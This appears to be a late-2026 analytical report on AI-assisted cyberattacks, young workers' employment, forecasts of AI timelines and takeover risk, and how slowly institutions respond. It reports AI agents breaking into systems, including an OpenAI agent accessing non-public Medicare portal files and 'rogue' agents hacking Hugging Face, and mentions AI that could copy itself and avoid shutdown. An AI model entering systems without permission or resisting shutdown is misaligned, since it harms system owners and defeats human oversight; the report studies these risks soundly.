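| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

By early 2026, AISI's estimates showed AI's cyber abilities improving faster than before. Yet the number of nationally significant attacks fell by 61% in the year to August 2026. A change in how the NCSC classifies attacks could account for part of the fall, and the numbers are volatile, with three software flaws linked to 29 of the previous year's cases. Still, these figures show no sign that harm was rising as fast as capability. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible.

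The trend seems to have changed just after the period those figures cover. In November, the NCSC reported a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some attacks had disabled services or breached systems, according to the statement quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The statement does not give the number of cases. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions "several" incidents.

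On 24 November, Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity (BACS) announced the country's first attacks with AI agents. Every attack it knew of at that point had compromised the victim's systems, according to Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI*. Two days later, BACS director Florian Schütz said five cases had been confirmed. Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* reports that three targeted critical infrastructure and that two of those succeeded but caused no major outages.

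*ИИ-агенты взломали критическую инфраструктуру Швейцарии* ("AI agents hacked Switzerland's critical infrastructure", 2026), on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that four out of five attacks succeeded. It also reports similar attacks in Italy and against the European Commission.

Four successes in five attacks is a poor estimate of how often such attacks work, because victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. If attackers had tried 500 targets and agencies had learned of only five cases, the true success rate could be below 1%. The five cases were also a tiny part of the total reported. BACS received 29,006 voluntary reports of all kinds and 145 mandatory ones in the second half of 2025, according to its *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026).

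A sudden rise is nonetheless plausible, because attackers were using newly available software that security teams had built to test their own defences, often with cheap open models. BACS estimated that the number of such tools on the internet had almost doubled since October. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch had found them on 8,105 internet hosts. Some of those hosts presumably belong to legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers.

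The NCSC found that the attacks relied on old weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and badly configured systems, but that attackers could now find them more quickly and cheaply. A gradual fall in costs can cause a sudden jump in harm. Suppose that breaking into a typical small company earns an attacker $500 but costs $600. If the cost falls by $50 every few months, attacks stay unprofitable until it drops below $500. Then every company of that kind becomes worth attacking at about the same time.

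The timing of the rise also fits the NCSC's estimate that cybersecurity has a buffer of four to six months to adapt before downloadable models match a new advance. By that estimate, equivalents of Claude Mythos Preview, which made a large advance in April, would be downloadable between August and October. But the fit may be a coincidence, because attackers don't need a model that good to try leaked passwords, and better tools could have caused the rise without better models.

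### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of possible harm in employment statistics is among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied payroll data on millions of American workers. They found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

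Much of the gap seems to come from reduced hiring. The Daily Maverick article describes a French study in which permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations after late 2022, compared with 8% in the least exposed. More recent research in France, Germany and Sweden suggests that hiring is also slowing in exposed jobs that require several years of experience.

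These studies do not establish how much of the change AI caused. The pattern is consistent with AI having an effect, because the fall is larger in exposed jobs and appears in more than one country. But the period began as interest rates were rising sharply, and many exposed jobs are in software and business services, where companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Those sectors might have cut junior hiring even without AI. In France, the 8% fall in the least exposed jobs suggests that part of the decline was not specific to exposed jobs.

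Individual job cuts can be just as hard to attribute. The OECD's monitor lists the airline Qantas's decision to cut 850 jobs as an AI incident, but Qantas is moving work to India as well as using more AI. Employers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve. Some replacements have already failed. In an SHL survey summarised by the monitor, employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to come back.

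Employment falls slowly even when hiring drops suddenly. Suppose an occupation hires all its young workers at 22 and stops counting them as young at 26, so a quarter of them are new each year. If hiring suddenly falls by 20% and stays at that level, the number of young workers falls by about 5% of its original level each year for four years, until it is 20% lower. A steady decline in employment therefore does not show that AI's effect on employers' decisions was gradual. Monthly hiring figures would give an earlier and clearer signal.

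### Which harms lag and which jump

Fraud and fake media probably come closest to the gradual model. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the incidents in MIT's tracker, and MIT AI Risk Repository finds that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Scams were also the largest group in Atherton's roundup, at 27 of 148 incidents. The yearly increase fits the spread of cheap tools to more criminals better than a sudden change in what the tools can do.

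| Harm | Relation to capability so far | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake media | Rises with wider use | Losses and failed attempts recorded by banks, with a common test for AI involvement |
| AI-assisted break-ins | Lagged, then probably jumped in autumn 2026 | Failed and successful attacks, counted the same way each year |
| Break-ins by agents during tests | May follow closely | Every break-in and near miss, with the number of runs for each model |
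| Fewer jobs for young workers | Lags, if AI is the cause | Hiring records linked to each employer's use of AI |
| Accidents with robots and vehicles | Unclear | Injuries per mile or per hour of operation |

The entry for young workers depends most on better data. If young people's employment fell equally at firms that used AI and at similar firms that didn't, AI use would be an unlikely explanation. A larger fall at the firms using AI would strengthen the case that AI was the cause, especially if hiring had followed the same trend in both groups before the first group adopted it.

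Victims and companies also have reasons to keep incidents private. MITRE, an American non-profit, launched a scheme in 2025 that lets companies report attacks on their AI systems in confidence. Such schemes could provide better counts if they published totals without naming the companies. They would also need to publish the dates of the incidents, or a batch of late reports could look like a sudden rise in attacks.

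No database can measure the trend in catastrophes that have not happened. If the hazard rate for some AI catastrophe had been 10% a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the chance of having none in the following four years would still have been 67%. At 1% a year, it would have been 96%. Four years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate, and even weaker evidence about whether the rate is rising.

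## What forecasters expect and why they disagree

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters concluded that AI could take over AI research within about a year. The largest expert surveys put similar-sounding milestones in the 2040s or later, but they took place before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Some of the gap also comes from differing definitions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists six events that a forecast might refer to. They include the first system with a given ability, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

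### Surveys from before November 2026

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and her colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the wording seems to account for the gap of almost 70 years.

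In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Multiplying the experts' 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, lower than the 50% that the median date alone suggests.

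### Extending the trend in coding uplift

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, builds mathematical models instead of polling experts. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without it.

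One of their methods extends the trend in coding uplift, u, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. Since u = 1 means that AI makes no difference, they assume that the gain, u − 1, grows exponentially. If the gain doubles every D months, and the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, it arrives after

D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months.

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 21 months, so the uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other starting values.

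| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Gain doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The first row uses the top of the range from a METR study. METR thought the study underestimated how much AI helps, because developers who expected it to help were less likely to take part. The last row uses what Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. Disagreement about how useful AI already is can therefore move the date by more than a year and a half.

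Three forecasters who shared a model and most of their evidence gave overall medians for the arrival of the Automated Coder that were more than two years apart. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

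### How METR's assessment changed the forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings. They start from METR's estimates for Anthropic, which imply an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times. Under Ryan Greenblatt's formula, individual researchers would have to be about 2.6 times as productive to produce that speed-up with compute fixed.

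The figure of 1.7 is uncertain because METR's estimate is uncertain. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase throughout that range, the AI-driven speed-up is between 1.2 and 2.1. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, so a speed-up of 1.2 would fit his forecast.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the AI Futures model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November 2026. That low estimate partly reflects a December 2025 revision, in which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved its forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The group has looked for the mistake in both the model's parameters and its structure, but has not reached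 a firm conclusion.

A forecaster who fully believed the 4% should have been slow to accept the new figure. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting a doubling if the large speed-up was real, and a 10% chance of reporting one by mistake if it wasn't. Starting from 4%, the report would raise the probability of a real speed-up only to 25%. Lifland and colleagues changed their estimate much more than that, which suggests that they trusted METR's measurement a lot, or never had much faith in the 4%.

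They then estimated when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" might arrive, which is roughly when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
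| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three rows leave out further acceleration from automation, so their forecasts could be too slow. The last row includes it, but depends on simulations that were improbable under the model. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most simulations that reached 1.7 by November were growing even faster than that. Tom Davidson's separate model also points to 2027, but only if AI can sustain an explosion through software improvements alone.

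The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most use Anthropic's data and some use estimates by its staff. If Anthropic's recent gains were mainly a delayed benefit of reinforcement learning, several of these dates would be too early for the same reason.

All the forecasters in the group now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. For example, if a milestone had a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it would reduce the overall chance to 42%.

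### Christiano's new estimates

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, gave similar warnings that month. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers pressed ahead without taking precautions that would significantly delay them.

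*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures in which Christiano described a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He added that any estimate was a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply the number.

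*On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that METR's assessment and AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science had changed Christiano's mind about the speed of AI progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thought AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He accepted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by compute, but noted that it also attracts far more investment. His comparison is weaker if AI did well in mathematics mainly because computers can check proofs.

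Christiano's older arguments for a gradual takeoff are partly compatible with these views. AI started helping with AI research early, as he predicted, but he had also expected large economic effects first. Under his 2018 definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Output grows by about 3% a year, or 13% over four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast. It would still count as slow if the economy took several years to change. Christiano says his clearest forecasting mistake has been to expect slower progress.

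### Forecasters who expect a slower path

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about the chance of a software-driven explosion. In this scenario, a feedback loop lets AI make perhaps ten years of progress in six months with a roughly fixed stock of chips. Erdil put the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence in such a loop, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

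Others also expect more time. Thomas Kwa used an eight-parameter model, which METR published in February 2026, to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032. Naam thinks the fast forecasts rely too much on benchmarks, because success on real tasks is growing more slowly. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasters should have moved their dates earlier, but he thinks some people have overreacted, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

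| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey, late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | Even chance by 2047 |
| FRI's experts, April–May 2026 | The panel agrees that AI outperforms most professionals in every non-physical job | It happens before 2100 | Median of 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
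| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Developers do not slow down | About one in three within a year |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Software-driven explosion | None stated | 10–20% within three years |

Differing definitions explain little of the gap between the forecasts of FRI's panel and the AI Futures Project. AI that can automate all white-collar work should also meet FRI's standard, yet the project estimates about a 50% chance of such AI before 2028. FRI's panel may allow extra time for its members to agree that AGI exists, but that would hardly add two decades. The panel had not seen METR's assessment, and only a new survey could show how much that evidence would change the panel's forecasts.

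### Pairing sceptics with people who worry

FRI had earlier tested whether people on opposite sides could resolve their disagreement by talking. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues describe the attempt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants exchanged arguments and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

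At the start of the study, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The most useful question they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would discover AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap on average.

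Both the sceptics and the worried group thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that people adapt, while the worried group gave more weight to arguments that AI could be different. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause any of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, with estimates of 30% and 40%.

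Disagreement about takeoff speed alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups' forecasts for 2100. If only a fast takeoff could cause a catastrophe, and the groups disagreed only about how likely a fast takeoff was, the sceptics would have to think it about 170 times less likely than the worried group did. If the worried group gave it a 50% chance, the sceptics would have to give it 0.3%, far below the 10–20% that Erdil gives for just the next three years. The sceptics were probably also more confident that people would notice the danger and stop it.

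### Comparing arguments from a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the same question by using language models to analyse Lex Fridman podcast interviews released between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, including unstated premises. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for the claims at the root of each disagreement.

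If people disagreed equally often about every kind of claim, each kind's share of the disagreements would match its share of the claims. The table compares that expected share with the actual one.

| Kind of claim | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

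One pair was the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun expects capability to rise gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from failures. Yampolskiy expects AI to keep improving and eventually modify itself, and thinks an existential failure would leave no second chance. Koçak and colleagues found that four of their other disagreements would disappear if the two agreed on whether progress will be gradual.

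The percentages need some caution because podcast guests are a selected group and language models supplied unstated premises for 76% of the conclusions. Human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but identifying the root disagreement requires further judgement. The method also pairs people who spoke years apart, so a guest in 2018 might have forecast differently from one in 2026 simply because AI was weaker then.

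Both studies suggest that people disagree mostly about how events will unfold, and much less about whether catastrophe would be bad. Physical limits matter mainly because they affect speed. Erdil and Kokotajlo, for example, disagree about how much progress is possible with a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forecasters' trust in institutions affects their estimates of the chance of catastrophe more than their estimates of when superintelligence will arrive. Christiano, for example, doubts that companies could prevent a dangerous model from being stolen, or that those in charge would notice problems in time.

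### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. A retrospective quoted in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* finds that she came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. She based the 30% figure mainly on one study of progress on a single image-recognition task.

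Surveyed experts have made similar mistakes. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark scores suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters have also expected change too soon. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that it had not happened across the industry and judges the prediction "clearly wrong". Amodei may have misjudged how quickly other companies would adopt the technology.

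*AI 2027* also overestimated the pace of progress at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. By November, METR's figures implied that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario, although other measures had been behind it. The scenario was also faster than its authors' median forecasts, although they called 2027 the single most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

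Within twelve months, the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines by years and then shortened them sharply. An estimate that moves so far in a year is a poor basis for a plan that depends on a particular date, even though forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes.

### How much weight the forecasts can bear

Nobody has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. Accurate forecasts of elections or benchmark scores show that a forecaster is careful, but they are weaker evidence that the forecaster's model of AI research is right.

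One more outcome would only partly settle the disagreement. Suppose a reader trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally, and takes their estimates of the chance of an explosion before 2029 to be 20% and 50%, respectively. If it happens, the reader should put about 71% on Kokotajlo's view. If it doesn't, the reader should put about 62% on Erdil's. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *AI #194* that an uneventful 2027 should make forecasters who expect fast progress somewhat less credible, but far from discredit them.

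Smaller predictions can be tested sooner. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. If Erdil's predictions come true and people are still directing AI research at the end of 2027, his account will look more plausible.

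Even Erdil gives a very fast takeoff within a few years a 10–20% chance, so expert judgement supports treating it as a serious possibility. But governments cannot use that judgement to determine whether the right figure is 20% or 50%, or which year to prepare for. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is equally bad whether it depends on the crucial events happening after 2027 or has no fallback if they happen later.

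## How long institutions take to respond

Since nobody can say which year to prepare for, governments need to know how long it takes to get a defence working. Recent AI laws in Europe and New York take two to seven years to go from first draft to binding duties. Models that anyone can download are only about four to seven months behind the best ones. Governments and companies have sometimes reacted within days or weeks, but mostly with investigations, plans and fixes for a minority of the known flaws.

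### Where a response can stop a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to wider damage. Policies for advanced AI mostly act on the first two steps, for example by making a model refuse dangerous requests. The paper uses "adaptation" for measures that act after a capability has spread. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

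A criminal group might use AI to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. Governments can help prevent this by cooperating to catch such groups, and the hospital can keep staff contact details private so that convincing fake emails are harder to write. If the group attacks anyway, the hospital can defend itself by training staff, sharing warnings with other hospitals and using AI to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them. If the attack succeeds, backup power, spare copies of records and a well-practised repair plan limit the damage to patients.

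The effects of these measures multiply. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence halves the share that succeed, and remedies halve the damage from each successful attack, total damage falls to an eighth, even though no single measure is especially effective. But if damage would otherwise double every four months, three doublings would bring it back to its old level in a year.

Society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues argue that known solutions often go unused because too few people understand them, institutions lack the money or skill, or countries fail to coordinate. Measures to reduce smoking took decades even after its dangers were widely understood.

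### Seat belts and the ozone layer

Institutions can lose time noticing a danger, deciding what to do, or carrying out the decision, and it matters where the delay occurs. Two older cases show how different the delays can be.

By the late 1930s, car crashes were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, but safety campaigns mostly blamed drivers rather than car design. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and new cars had to have belts from 1968. Most people didn't wear them, and no state required adults to do so until New York did in December 1984. Even counting only from 1959, it took seven years for Congress to act and another 18 for the first state to require adults to wear belts.

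Detecting the damage to the ozone layer took longer than agreeing on a treaty or, in rich countries, phasing out the chemicals responsible. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A few countries restricted CFC sprays in the 1970s, but most governments waited for stronger evidence. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, and rich countries ended almost all production of CFCs by the start of 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010.

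The ozone treaty is one of the great successes of international regulation, yet rich countries did not stop producing CFCs until more than 21 years after the first warning. The treaty also had advantages that AI policy lacks. Fairly few companies made CFCs, those companies could develop substitutes, and the chemicals did not become more potent during the negotiations.

### From draft to duty in Europe and New York

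The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Companies that supply AI for these purposes must manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add some after ChatGPT appeared 19 months later.

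The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and most of its high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. But the technical standards companies would use to comply fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement. The postponement became law on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the deadline. The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

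The EU took 39 months to turn the draft AI Act into law and only eight months to postpone its main duties. The postponement may have been sensible, because a duty that companies don't know how to meet offers little protection. But people will wait at least six years and seven months from the Commission's proposal for the protection it promised.

New York moved faster than Europe. Legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June, and the governor signed it in December after negotiating changes. According to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction. The law is much narrower than Europe's. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Such a law needs fewer technical standards but leaves more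 of the protection to the companies.

### Official reactions to two break-ins

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have shortened only the delay after discovery, and OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the break-in.

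Two weeks after OpenAI's message, the prime minister announced a taskforce and a forensic investigation. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a minister also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the resulting review. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* lists a new regulator, compulsory incident reports and a possible crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. It also reports that the agent had broken no existing Australian law.

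Two months from notice to decision is fast, but Australia was already preparing AI standards before it knew of the break-in. Legislation may take much longer. In September a government minister expected to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* ("Australia tightens control over AI after an OpenAI agent hacks a state portal"). By November the government planned to introduce it only in 2027, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends.

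The attack on Hugging Face became known much sooner. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. Members of Congress cited the attack when they proposed a law requiring developers to build "kill switches" that can shut their models down quickly. On 9 September a Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

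At the subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would let China take the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found that existing American law may not make clear who is liable.

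More than eleven weeks after the attack, Congress had asked questions and drafted bills but had not placed any new duty on developers. Institutions in the United States noticed the problem within days but were slow to decide on a response, whereas those in Australia took longer to notice than to decide.

### What defenders did with a head start

Companies can act without waiting for a law. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model as good at finding them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, including some in power, water and healthcare.

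Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and that several were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The table shows figures for 2 November from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which covered flaws of every severity that Mythos Preview and other Claude models had found in open-source software.

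| Stage | Flaws | Share of possible flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Patched | 629 | 1.7% |

(Anthropic reported many flaws directly to maintainers without outside review, so the rows are not a strict sequence.) If maintainers kept patching about 90 flaws a month, the average since April, they would need around four years to clear the 4,458 unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair. But the list of possible flaws is still growing.

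*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings. That number rose by 15 between early September and early November, while Anthropic found almost 12,000 more possible flaws. VulnCheck also traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Attackers may not have found the rest useful, or the defenders' head start may have worked.

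Organisations that could repair their own code did much better, because they did not have to send a report to a volunteer and wait. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used an older public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. By August, Anthropic was letting business customers scan their code with Claude Mythos 5 and had promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits help maintainers use AI, but maintainers who already have more reports than they can read mainly need more people to help them.

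A patch also protects only the users who install it, and its release can show attackers where the flaw was. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said in November that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Ten hours can't be typical of all flaws if attackers used only two of VulnCheck's 442. But for the few flaws they do want to use, a two-week repair would give them almost two weeks to attack.

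### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

The restricted release of Mythos Preview was meant to use the adaptation buffer, the delay before comparable models become widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes this delay as a chance to prepare, because the best models show what criminals will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that governments cannot keep a given AI ability out of criminals' hands indefinitely, because it keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land has enough in their soil. Inspectors would have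 to watch a growing number of people and would become less effective.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous ability, and researchers can forecast it earlier, so that preparation begins before any model has it. Even without a precise forecast, governments could stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and help power companies plan for a major cyberattack, which would be useful even if the threat took an unexpected form.

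Institutions seem to have little time to respond before other developers match the most capable models. On general capability tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, two leading Chinese models are four to seven months behind, close to the NCSC's estimate of four to six. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, though not all of those models would be open-weight.

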